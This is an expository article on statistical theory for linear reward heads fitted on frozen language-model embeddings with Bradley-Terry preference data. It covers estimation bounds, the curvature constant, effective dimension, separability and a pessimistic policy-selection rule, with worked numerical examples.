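# Linear reward heads on frozen pretrained features in Bradley-Terry preference learning

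## How a linear reward head is trained on frozen embeddings

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers of language models use reward models to rank candidate answers and to steer further training, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write such a function by hand, so developers fit it to human choices between responses. Usually they fit a whole neural network with billions of weights. Another approach fits far fewer. It keeps a pretrained language model fixed (the frozen backbone), takes a list of numbers from it for each prompt and response, and fits a single weight vector (the linear reward head) that turns the list into a reward. Because so few weights are fitted, statisticians can bound how far the fitted head lies from the best one, whatever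 the size of the backbone. Even the best head may predict preferences poorly if the frozen numbers lack the relevant information.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

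To learn from such choices one has to assume something about how they arise from rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, rewrites each strength as the exponential of a reward, which gives the form that reward models use:

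P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These odds depend only on the gap, not on who is judging. Pooled data from two equal-sized groups of annotators with firm and opposite tastes would therefore look like data from one group choosing at random.

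### From hidden states to an embedding

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called a hidden state, and the model normally uses the top layer's hidden states to predict the next token. To score a response, a developer feeds in the prompt and response together, removes the part of the model that makes predictions, and keeps the hidden states. A 200-token response produces 200 vectors, which the developer reduces to one in a step called pooling.

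Most reward models take the hidden state of the last token. In a model that reads left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can summarise the entire response, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) points out. The main alternative is to average the hidden states over the response tokens. Averaging weights all tokens equally, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that this dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens.

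Neither last-token pooling nor averaging is consistently better. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained reward models with each kind of pooling on the same three backbones and scored them on RM-Bench, a test of pairwise judgments. Last-token pooling scored higher with Phi-3.5-mini (58.0 against 54.7), averaging scored higher with Qwen3-4B (69.4 against 67.6), and the two tied at 67.3 with Qwen3-8B. These scores are only loose guidance for a linear head on frozen features, because they included prompt tokens in the average, used small nonlinear heads and adapted the backbones during training. The choice of layer also matters, and the top layer is the default but not necessarily the best.

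The pooled vector is the embedding, or feature vector, phi(x, y), a list of d numbers for prompt x and response y. Liu and colleagues list d for common models: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. A tenfold larger network thus brings only twice as many features. The linear reward head is a vector w of the same length, and the reward is their inner product:

r(x, y) = w · phi(x, y).

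### Logistic regression on difference vectors

While the backbone stays frozen, phi(x, y) never changes, and the developer can compute it once for every response and store it. Take the i-th comparison and subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. Call the result the difference vector z_i. The Bradley-Terry probability of the observed choice is then

p_i = sigmoid(w · z_i),

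and the text, the prompt and the network have all dropped out of the problem. What remains is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with difference vectors as inputs. It has no intercept. An intercept would add a fixed bonus for whichever response came first in the pair, and the Bradley-Terry model has no such bonus.

The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the head that makes the n observed choices most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the average negative log-probability:

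L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p_i = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−w · z_i)).

Differentiating once gives the gradient, and differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

gradient = −(1/n) Σ (1 − p_i) z_i

Hessian = (1/n) Σ p_i (1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ

A gradient step moves w towards each difference vector in proportion to 1 − p_i, the probability that the current head gives to the choice the person did not make. This weight is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 when the head confidently ranks the rejected option higher. A mislabelled pair therefore gets the most weight when the head confidently ranks it correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the weight as largest for pairs with similar scores, which is not quite right.

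The loss is convex because its curvature along any direction v, (1/n) Σ p_i (1 − p_i)(v · z_i)², is a sum of nonnegative terms. Every local minimum is therefore global, and fits run to convergence on the same data reach the same loss. The Hessian is the comparison covariance Σ_D = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ with each term weighted by p_i (1 − p_i). Σ_D records which feature directions the comparisons cover. At w = 0 every weight is 1/4, so the Hessian is Σ_D / 4.

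Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. If embeddings have norm at most L and allowed heads have norm at most B, reward gaps stay within 2LB, and each comparison's curvature factor is at least 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). This lower bound is about 0.1 for LB = 1 but about 0.00005 for LB = 5, because the loss is nearly flat where predictions are very confident. A similar constant appears in their bound on the estimation error.

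### One gradient step by hand

Suppose embeddings have three features and the data has two comparisons on different prompts.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Comparison 2 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (1, −2, 0) |

Training starts from w = (0, 0, 0). Both gaps are zero, both probabilities are 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The gradient is −½ [0.5 (1, 1, 0) + 0.5 (1, −2, 0)] = (−0.5, 0.25, 0). A gradient descent step of size 1 gives w = (0.5, −0.25, 0).

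The first comparison now has a reward gap of 0.25 and a probability of 0.56, and the second has a gap of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The loss has fallen to 0.445. In the next step, the first comparison will have a weight of 0.44 and the second a weight of 0.27, because the head already fits the second better.

Two properties of this toy case carry over to real embeddings. First, no finite w minimizes the loss. The heads (1, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0) all rank both pairs correctly, each with a lower loss than the one before. The loss also has no finite minimizer whenever some head ranks every training pair correctly. Such a head always exists if the difference vectors are linearly independent, which is easy to arrange with 4,096 features and 3,000 comparisons. In practice, people cap the length of w, as Zhu and colleagues do, or add a penalty on it. Second, training never changes the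 weight on the third feature.

### What the labels cannot identify

In the table, both responses to a prompt have the same third feature, 3 for the first prompt and 1 for the second, so subtraction removes it. More generally, adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to the reward changes both responses' rewards by the same amount. The reward gap and the probability of every possible label stay the same, so even infinitely many comparisons would not reveal c(x). The simplest case is the bias term that software libraries often add to a linear layer. It cancels in every comparison and receives no gradient.

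*OR Else* (2026) notes that comparisons do not identify the zero of the reward scale, so a positive reward does not necessarily mean that a response is good. Similarly, a reward of 2 on one prompt does not necessarily indicate a better response than a reward of 1 on another. The arbitrary offset does not affect the choice among responses to a single prompt, because it shifts all their rewards equally.

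The labels also leave w undetermined in some directions, which can be harmful. If v · z_i = 0 for every comparison, adding a multiple of v to w doesn't change the likelihood of the data. Suppose both responses in every training pair are in English, and some direction in the embedding encodes only language. No difference vector has a component along that direction, so the data contains no information about whether people would rather read French. Because the gradient is always a combination of difference vectors, training never changes the head's weight along that direction. The weight stays at zero if training starts from zero, and keeps its random initial value if the head is initialised randomly. If a policy then begins to answer in French, the effect of the language on its reward comes from the initialisation.

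The two toy comparisons are not enough to tell whether the third feature depends only on the prompt or varies between responses in other pairs. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of w to sum to zero, which removes the ambiguity when each response has its own indicator feature and a chain of comparisons links all the responses. With general embeddings, the untested directions depend on the data, so no fixed constraint removes them.

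### Three ways to train

Standard reward-model training attaches the same scalar head but updates every weight in the network, which is called full fine-tuning. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual architecture as a Transformer and a linear layer that developers typically train together. The 70-billion-parameter reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and adds a layer that maps the hidden state at the end of the response to a scalar. Full fine-tuning changes phi, so the difference vectors and the comparison covariance also change, and the loss is no longer convex in the trained weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, had trainable features, and that they hold phi fixed to simplify the analysis.

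Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle option between freezing the pretrained model and fine-tuning all of it. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds a trainable correction, giving W + (α/r) B A in the notation of *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), where B and A are thin matrices of rank r and α sets the scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The reward head has no useful pretrained weights, so it must be trained too. Mintlify's *reward trainer* guide accordingly has users list it separately from the adapters. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about two thirds of the compute, though the evidence comes from supervised and reinforcement learning, not reward models. For a theorist, LoRA has the same drawback as full fine-tuning because it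 changes the embeddings.

Training only the head simplifies theoretical analysis, but it is also practical, mainly because it takes little compute. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on stored embeddings of 10,000 comparisons in 28 seconds on a CPU, while training Gemma-2B with LoRA on the same number took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. When another reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators, the embedding-based models performed about as well as the LoRA model on harmlessness data. They did worse on helpfulness data, where the LoRA model gained more from plentiful and accurate labels.

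Many frozen-backbone models in practice have nonlinear heads. *OR Else*, for example, uses a frozen Llama-3.2-1B backbone and a two-layer head with about a million weights, compared with 2,048 for a linear head. After three passes over 8,000 pairs, the model ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly. Noisy labels, the training settings or the frozen features could each explain this, and the accuracy alone is not enough to tell them apart. With a nonlinear head, the training loss is also no longer convex, and the theory of logistic regression no longer applies.

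### Policy and coverage

A policy gives each response y a probability π(y | x) for each prompt x. A language model is a policy, and so is the procedure that samples sixteen answers and returns the one with the highest reward. The value of a policy is its average reward over prompts and responses. With a linear head, this average equals w · m, where m is the policy's average embedding, so two policies with the same m have the same value even if their responses are very different.

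Coverage is how well the comparisons have tested the feature directions on which a policy's reward depends. Zhu and colleagues measure it with the length of (Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) (m − v), where m is the policy's average embedding, v is a fixed reference embedding and λ is a small regularisation constant. A smaller length means better coverage. They subtract v because comparisons only test differences between embeddings. In their example, two responses to one prompt have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). Without a reference, the length for the first embedding grows without bound as λ shrinks, but its difference from the second, (0, 1), is well covered. In the three-feature case above, with λ = 0.01, a policy whose average embedding differs from the reference by one unit has a length of 1.05 if the difference lies along the first feature, 0.66 along the second and 10 along the third. Collecting the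 same two comparisons a thousand times would not change Σ_D or these three lengths.

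## Zhu, Jiao and Jordan's estimation bound for a linear reward head

In Lemma 3.1, Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the fitted head when the backbone is frozen. The bound depends on the number of features, the number of comparisons, the largest possible reward gap and the feature directions that the comparisons cover.

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan assume that the embedding phi(x, y) is known and fixed, with Euclidean norm at most L, and that the true reward is w* · phi(x, y) for some head w* with norm at most B. They also assume that the labels are drawn independently from the Bradley-Terry model with that reward. The strongest assumption is that w* exists. The lemma does not apply under misspecification, when no head on the given features reproduces the true reward differences.

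The estimate ŵ is the MLE among heads of length at most B. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + λB² ).

C is a universal constant, and γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. The norm on the left weights each direction by how much the comparisons vary along it: ‖v‖² = vᵀ(Σ_D + λI)v, where Σ_D is the comparison covariance.

For very small λ, the squared norm of the error is (1/n) Σ (z_i · (ŵ − w*))², the mean squared error of the reward gaps on the training pairs. The lemma therefore bounds the root-mean-square error of these gaps. Quadrupling the number of comparisons while keeping Σ_D fixed halves the bound's main term.

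Zhu and colleagues treat the pairs as fixed and only the labels as random, so they need no assumption about where the prompts came from. However, their guarantee is informative only about directions that occur in the pairs. Their lemma extends a 2015 theorem by Shah and others, in which every item has its own indicator feature. A lower-bound argument like the one in the 2015 paper shows that no estimator can improve on the d/n rate in general.

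### The proof

Let h_i be the embedding of the response shown first minus that of the response shown second, and let b_i be 1 if the person chose the first and 0 otherwise. The vector h_i equals the earlier z_i up to sign, so replacing z_i with h_i leaves Σ_D unchanged. Let ℓ(w) be the average loss, Δ the error ŵ − w*, and S the matrix Σ_D + λI.

**The gradient at the true head is pure noise.** At w* the gradient of the loss, which statisticians call the score, is

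g = −(1/n) Σ e_i h_i, where e_i = b_i − sigmoid(w* · h_i).

Each e_i is a label minus its own probability, so it has mean zero, and so does g.

**The loss curves upwards by at least γ.** The Hessian at any allowed head is the average of h_i h_iᵀ with weights p_i(1 − p_i), none of which is below γ. Taylor's theorem on the segment from w* to ŵ then gives

ℓ(ŵ) ≥ ℓ(w*) + g · Δ + (γ/2) ΔᵀΣ_DΔ.

Because ŵ minimises the loss, ℓ(ŵ) is at most ℓ(w*). Hence (γ/2) ΔᵀΣ_DΔ ≤ −g · Δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most G‖Δ‖, where G² = gᵀS⁻¹g. (Zhu and colleagues write γ in place of γ/2, a slip that the constant C absorbs.)

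**The noise is small.** Stack the h_i as the rows of a matrix X and the e_i in a vector e. Then G² = eᵀMe, with M = (1/n²) X S⁻¹ Xᵀ. The e_i are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish on average, and each e_i² has a mean of at most 1/4. The average of G² is therefore at most a quarter of the trace of M. If Σ_D has eigenvalues μ_1, …, μ_d, the nonzero eigenvalues of M are (1/n) μ_k/(μ_k + λ). There are at most d of them and none exceeds 1/n, so the trace is at most d/n. A tail inequality for quadratic forms by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang turns this average into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

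G² ≤ C₁ (d + log(1/δ)) / n.

The bound adds log(1/δ) to d instead of multiplying d by it, because no single direction of noise contributes more than 1/n. Lowering the failure probability δ from one in twenty to one in a million therefore increases d + log(1/δ) by only about 11.

**Combining the pieces.** Two heads of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so λ‖Δ‖₂² ≤ 4λB², where ‖Δ‖₂ is the ordinary length. Adding γ/2 times this to both sides of the earlier inequality gives

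(γ/2) ‖Δ‖² ≤ G‖Δ‖ + 2γλB².

This is a quadratic inequality in ‖Δ‖, and it implies ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2G/γ + 2B√λ. Substituting the bound on G gives the lemma.

The proof needs the e_i to have mean zero, which fails if someone tampers with the labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let an adversary rewrite a fraction α of the labels, and their bound gains a term of order √α/γ that more data does not shrink. With 1% of labels rewritten and γ = 0.105, √α/γ is about 0.95. Random flips at a known rate q do less damage because, with a suitably corrected loss, they only multiply the statistical term by 1/(1 − 2q), which is 1.25 when people misreport one choice in ten.

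The bound also assumes that comparisons are independent, which pairs from the same ranking are not. InstructGPT's developers had annotators rank several responses and then split each ranking into pairs. For this procedure, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form (Theorem 4.2), in which n is the number of rankings, so splitting a ranking of four responses into six pairs does not make n six times larger.

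### The curvature constant γ

For a pair with win probability p, the curvature factor p(1 − p) is also the variance of the label. If no allowed head gives a reward gap larger than R, the smallest possible value is

γ = 1 / (2 + e^R + e^(−R)).

| Largest gap R | Chance that the better response wins | γ | 1/γ | 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 12 |
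| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,028 | 148 |

Large gaps are hard to measure because the labels become almost deterministic. At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. A dataset of 50,000 such comparisons would contain two or three upsets, too few to tell a gap of 10 from one of 11.

Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about R. They put LB in the exponent in the statement of Lemma 3.1, but use 2LB in its proof, in Theorem 4.2 and in their theorem on nonlinear rewards. The correct value is 2LB, because two embeddings of length L can point in opposite directions. Their difference vector then has length 2L, and its product with a head of length B can reach 2LB. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, also arrive at 2LB under the same assumptions. With LB = 5, the misprint would make the main term of the bound about 146 times too small.

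According to Zhou and colleagues, the factor 1/γ appears in nearly all existing theory of RLHF. Part of this factor comes from the method of proof, because Lemma 3.1 applies the worst-case curvature to every comparison, even if most are between responses with nearly equal rewards. Li and colleagues measure error in a norm built from the Hessian, which gives each comparison its own curvature. For a fixed dataset, their guarantee has no separate factor of 1/γ. Since the Hessian is never smaller than γΣ_D, converting their bound to the norm of the comparison covariance multiplies it by at most 1/√γ. At R = 10, this factor is 148, while 1/γ is 22,028. Their estimator approximates the MLE in one pass, updating the head once per comparison.

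The factor can shrink further when the learner chooses which pairs to show. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) bound the regret of a learner that picks a pair in each of T rounds, where regret is the total reward lost by not always showing the best response. For linear rewards, the bound is of order d√T + d³/γ, up to logarithms. The leading term is free of γ because a successful learner ends up comparing good responses with each other, where gaps are near zero and curvature is near 1/4. But with d = 2,048, R = 10, and constants and logarithms set to 1, the second term is larger until T exceeds 10²¹, so the improvement is theoretical for heads on language-model embeddings. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) similarly replaces the worst curvature over all allowed parameters with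 the curvature at the true one.

However, *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) shows that some exponential dependence on the length of the true parameter is unavoidable if the inputs are only assumed to be sub-Gaussian, a condition much weaker than Gaussianity that all bounded vectors satisfy. This result concerns the MLE's excess loss, the amount by which its expected loss on new data exceeds that of the best head. For Gaussian inputs, the bound on excess loss grows only polynomially with that length. Difference vectors of embeddings are bounded, but they are not guaranteed to be close to Gaussian.

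### Why the size of the backbone drops out

The network that produced the embeddings does not appear in the proof. Its weights, whether there are a billion or a hundred billion, are fixed before the labels arrive, so only the d weights of the head can adapt to noise in the labels.

Take d = 2,048, the embedding length of Llama-3.2-1B, with n = 50,000 and R = 2. Setting C to 1 and ignoring the small terms in δ and λ gives

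(1/0.105) × √(2,048 / 50,000) ≈ 1.9.

Setting C to 1 is about right. Following the explicit constants through the proof, with δ = 0.05, gives 2.0 plus 2B√λ.

The guarantee of 1.9 is weak because the true gaps lie between −2 and 2, so an all-zero head, which requires no data, already has a root-mean-square error of at most 2. The actual error is probably much smaller. Chardon and colleagues recall the classical result that for large n, 2n times the excess loss of the MLE follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Here, this implies a root-mean-square error of roughly 0.4 if all true gaps are near zero and 0.6 if they are all near 2. The lemma is more useful for showing how error scales than for predicting its size.

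Comparing this with a fully trained network requires a method that works for any class of reward functions. Ben Yahmed and colleagues keep every function whose total log-loss on the data is within a margin of the lowest in the class. The true function stays in this set with high probability if the margin grows with the logarithm of the covering number N, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy. The bounds in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

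For a linear head, the covering number is easy to bound. At most (1 + 2B/ε)^d balls of radius ε suffice to cover a ball of radius B in d dimensions, so

log N ≤ d log(1 + 2B/ε).

With L = B = 1, moving the head by ε changes a reward gap by at most 2ε. An accuracy of 1/50,000 therefore requires ε = 1/100,000, which gives log N ≤ 2,048 × 12.2, or about 25,000. For a network with p trainable parameters, p replaces d if the rewards are equally sensitive to those parameters. With p = 2 billion, the bound on log N is about 24 billion.

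The loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so the confidence width grows with the square root of the margin. The network's width is therefore about √(2,000,000,000 / 2,048) ≈ 990 times the linear head's. Replacing d with p in Lemma 3.1 would raise the bound from 1.9 to about 1,900, although the error in a reward gap cannot exceed 4 when the true and estimated gaps both lie between −2 and 2.

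Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that large networks generalise badly. A covering number counts every function that the network can represent, including those that training would never reach. Sun and colleagues' LoRA model had far more trainable weights than their models on stored embeddings, yet it did better on helpfulness data. The general method can also be uninformative for a linear head. With the constants that Ben Yahmed and colleagues give, the margin in this example is about 4.5 million, while no allowed head can have a total loss above about 106,000, so the confidence set excludes no allowed head.

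Zhu and colleagues also bound the error for nonlinear rewards whose values and first two derivatives with respect to the parameters are bounded. That bound has an additional term that comes from the second derivative and does not vanish as n grows. They leave open whether this term can be removed. For a linear head the second derivative is zero, so the bound reduces to Lemma 3.1.

### From the norm to widths in single directions

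Let ρ be the right-hand side of Lemma 3.1. The heads within ρ of ŵ in the comparison-covariance norm form an ellipsoid, which is the confidence set. For a difference u between two embeddings, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|u · (w − ŵ)| ≤ ρ √(uᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹u)

for every head w in the set. The estimated reward difference can thus be off by this much either way, and the confidence width is twice as large.

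Suppose there are two features, Σ_D = diag(0.9, 0.01), and λ is negligible. The square root is 1/√0.9 ≈ 1.05 for a unit difference along the first feature and 1/√0.01 = 10 for a unit difference along the second, so the same fit gives an interval about 9.5 times as wide for the second. If ρ = 0.1, the first reward difference is known to within 0.105 and the second to within 1.

If n = 50,000, halving both widths would take 150,000 more comparisons with the same mix. The existing comparisons contain the equivalent of 500 unit differences along the second feature, so adding 1,500 pairs that differ by one unit along that feature alone would halve its width with a hundredth as many new comparisons. Zhu and colleagues accordingly suggest that a learner free to choose its comparisons should look for the pair whose difference vector has the largest value of this square root.

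If no comparison varies along u, only λ keeps the width finite. Zhu and colleagues recommend λ = (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²n), which makes the two terms in the lemma equal. Then ρ and √λ both shrink like 1/√n, so for a unit u the width ρ/√λ stays at C√2 B however many comparisons one collects. The cap on the head's length already implies the same bound up to a constant factor.

The factor √d appears in ρ because the ellipsoid covers all directions at once. The large-sample standard error for a single direction chosen before seeing the labels has no such factor. But a developer who searches for a high-reward policy after fitting the head does not choose the direction in advance, and the search tends to find directions in which the head overestimates reward. The pessimistic estimator therefore needs a guarantee that holds for all directions at once.

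### Effective dimension

In the proof, the trace of M is exactly (1/n) Σ μ_k/(μ_k + λ), and Zhu and colleagues replace the sum by d. Keeping it gives a sharper bound in terms of the effective dimension,

d_eff(λ) = Σ μ_k / (μ_k + λ).

A direction adds almost 1 to d_eff when its eigenvalue μ_k is far above λ, 1/2 when μ_k = λ, and almost 0 when μ_k is far below λ. The rest of the proof is the same, with d_eff in place of d.

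Suppose the 2,048 eigenvalues are μ_k = k⁻², and let λ = 0.0001. The first 99 eigenvalues exceed λ, and the hundredth equals it. Summing μ_k/(μ_k + λ) over all the eigenvalues gives an effective dimension of about 152. In the example with 50,000 comparisons, the main term of the bound drops from 1.9 to about 0.5. With B = 1, the other term, √(λB²), is 0.01.

The count depends heavily on λ. With the same eigenvalues, it is about 15 directions at λ = 0.01 and about 1,116 at λ = 0.000001. Increasing λ lowers the effective dimension but raises λB², so stronger regularisation cannot make the bound arbitrarily small.

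The head can be inaccurate in some directions even when the effective dimension is small. A small effective dimension makes ρ small because the comparisons vary mostly along a few directions, but they then provide little information about the others. Along the thousandth eigenvector in this example, the possible error is 0.5/√0.000101, or about 50 per unit of difference. The cap on the head's length already limits that error to 2, so the data does not reduce it further.

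Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a regret bound by Verma and others for very wide networks, whose training behaves almost linearly. The bound depends on an effective dimension of the network's features rather than the number of its weights, which is another reason not to take the factor of 990 as a prediction.

### Separable comparisons and the missing MLE

Lemma 3.1 is about the best head of length at most B. Without that cap there may be no best head, as in the earlier example with two comparisons. Chardon and colleagues state that, when the inputs span the whole space, the unconstrained MLE exists if and only if no nonzero head w separates the data, that is, satisfies w · z_i ≥ 0 for every training pair.

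Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens. Take n difference vectors in general position, which means that any d of them, or all of them if there are fewer, are linearly independent. Each vector can carry either of two labels, so there are 2ⁿ possible labellings. The number that some head reproduces perfectly is

C(n, d) = 2 Σ (n − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

With d = 2 features, a head can fit all 4 labellings of two comparisons, 6 of the 8 labellings of three, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. When n is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so C(n, d) = 2ⁿ. A head can therefore fit up to d comparisons perfectly whatever people chose, even if they chose at random. If a head on 2,048 features ranks all of its 2,000 training pairs correctly, that is no evidence about whether the features contain human preferences.

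Exactly half of the labellings are separable at n = 2d, and for large d the fraction falls sharply around that point. With 2,048 features, coin-toss labels are separable about 99.9% of the time for 3,900 comparisons and about 0.1% of the time for 4,300. For 50,000 comparisons, the probability is practically zero.

Real preferences are easier to separate than coin tosses because the true head ranks most pairs correctly. Candès and Sur, whose result Chardon and colleagues describe, extended Cover's analysis to Gaussian inputs with a real signal. They found a sharp threshold for d/n, above which the MLE almost never exists and below which it almost always does. The threshold depends on signal strength, so having more than 2d comparisons does not guarantee that the MLE exists. If the data is nearly separable, the MLE exists but tends to be overconfident, with predicted probabilities too close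 to 0 or 1.

The cap on the length of w guarantees that the loss has a minimum, but if some head ranks every comparison strictly correctly, the minimizing w has length exactly B. The data then determines only the direction of the head, and the developer's choice of B determines how confident the model is. Lemma 3.1 still holds, but with n = d and R = 2 its main term is 9.5, more than twice the largest possible error of 4. The main term first falls below 4 at about 11,600 comparisons.

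## Choosing responses with an uncertain head: the pessimistic estimator

The greedy rule picks the response with the highest estimated reward under the fitted head. It can fail even when the estimation bound holds, because the bound allows large errors along directions that few comparisons cover. Zhu and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.9 with a four-action linear bandit, which has one prompt and four possible responses.

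### Four responses and one unlucky comparison

| Response | Embedding | True reward | Estimated reward after an upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The true head is w* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so a4 is the best response. The data consists of n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2, where a1 − a2 = (0, 1, 0), and one comparison of a2 with a3, where a2 − a3 = (1, 0, 0). Only the comparison of a2 with a3 therefore gives information about the first weight.

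The reward of a2 is one unit lower than that of a3, but a2 still beats a3 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. When a2 wins, the only evidence about the first weight points the wrong way. The likelihood increases with that weight, so only the cap on the head's length (B = 2 here) limits how large the weight gets. For large n, the MLE is then about (1.36, 0.10, −1.46), and the greedy rule picks a1, whose reward is 1.0 lower than that of a4.

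The MLE still satisfies Lemma 3.1 in this case. The error of 2.36 in the first weight adds only 2.36/√n to the norm in the lemma, because only one of the n comparisons varies along that feature. The norm shrinks as n grows, but the greedy rule makes the same mistake just as often, and its expected loss converges to about 0.27.

Theorem 3.9 gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the expected loss for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500 because it first narrows down the value of the second weight. That step is unnecessary, because whenever the first weight is positive, a1 has a higher estimate than a4 and a2 has a higher estimate than a3, so the greedy rule picks a1 or a2 whatever the second weight is. An upset makes the first weight positive unless a1 has also won nearly all its comparisons with a2, in which case the cap can keep the first weight from being positive. The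 chance of this exception is at most about 2%, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The pessimistic estimator scores each policy by the lowest value that any head in the confidence set gives it. Let m(π) be the policy's average embedding, v a fixed reference vector, ρ the radius from Lemma 3.1 and S the matrix Σ_D + λI. For a vector u, write ‖u‖_S⁻¹ for √(uᵀS⁻¹u), which is large when the comparisons have hardly tested u. The score has a closed form:

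score(π) = ŵ · (m(π) − v) − ρ ‖m(π) − v‖_S⁻¹.

The first term is the estimated value relative to v, and the second is the most that any head in the ellipsoid can reduce it. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues also restrict the confidence set to heads of length at most B. The closed form ignores this restriction, so it is less than or equal to the true minimum.

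Suppose candidate A has an estimated reward of 1.0 that could be off by 0.2 either way, and candidate B has an estimate of 1.4 that could be off by 0.9. The greedy rule picks B. The pessimistic scores are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, so the pessimistic rule picks A.

With only two candidates, B may well be the better choice. The argument for pessimism is stronger when a developer searches many candidates. If a thousand poorly tested responses all have a true reward of 0.5, and their estimation errors are spread from −0.9 to 0.9, the highest estimate will be near 1.4. That response will beat A on estimated reward, even though A's true reward is at least 0.8.

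This example uses the four-response problem with v = 0, negligible λ, C = 1 and δ = 0.05. No allowed head gives a compared pair a reward gap above 1.63, so the radius is about 17.9/√n. The norm is √n for a2 and slightly more for a1, so their penalties stay at about 17.9 however large n is. The norm is zero for a3 and √(n/(n − 1)) for a4. (The appendix omits the square root.) With n = 100,000 and an upset, the scores are about −16.4 for a1, −16.5 for a2, 0 for a3 and 0.04 for a4.

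The pessimistic rule therefore picks the best response, a4. With fewer than about 32,000 comparisons, the penalty on a4 usually exceeds its estimated advantage of 0.1, so the rule picks a3 instead, for a loss of 0.1. By Theorem 3.9, the general bound on the rule's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

With many prompts, the algorithm penalises the norm of the policy's average embedding minus v. A simpler version penalises each response separately and picks the response with the best score for each prompt. This version is more cautious, because the average of the norms is at least the norm of the average. For example, suppose a policy's embedding is v + u on half the prompts and v − u on the other half. Errors along u cancel when the policy's value is averaged over prompts, so the policy-level penalty is zero, but the simpler version still penalises the responses in both halves.

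### Why only the target policy needs coverage

Theorem 3.2 compares the chosen policy π̂ with the best policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

value(π*) − value(π̂) ≤ 2ρ ‖m(π*) − v‖_S⁻¹.

(The theorem as stated omits the 2, which the constant in ρ absorbs.) The proof takes a few lines. By Lemma 3.1, w* lies in the confidence set with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, no policy's score exceeds its true value relative to v, and no score falls short of that value by more than twice the penalty. Hence

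w* · (m(π̂) − v) ≥ score(π̂) ≥ score(π*) ≥ w* · (m(π*) − v) − 2ρ ‖m(π*) − v‖_S⁻¹.

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest score. The terms in v cancel, and rearranging gives the theorem.

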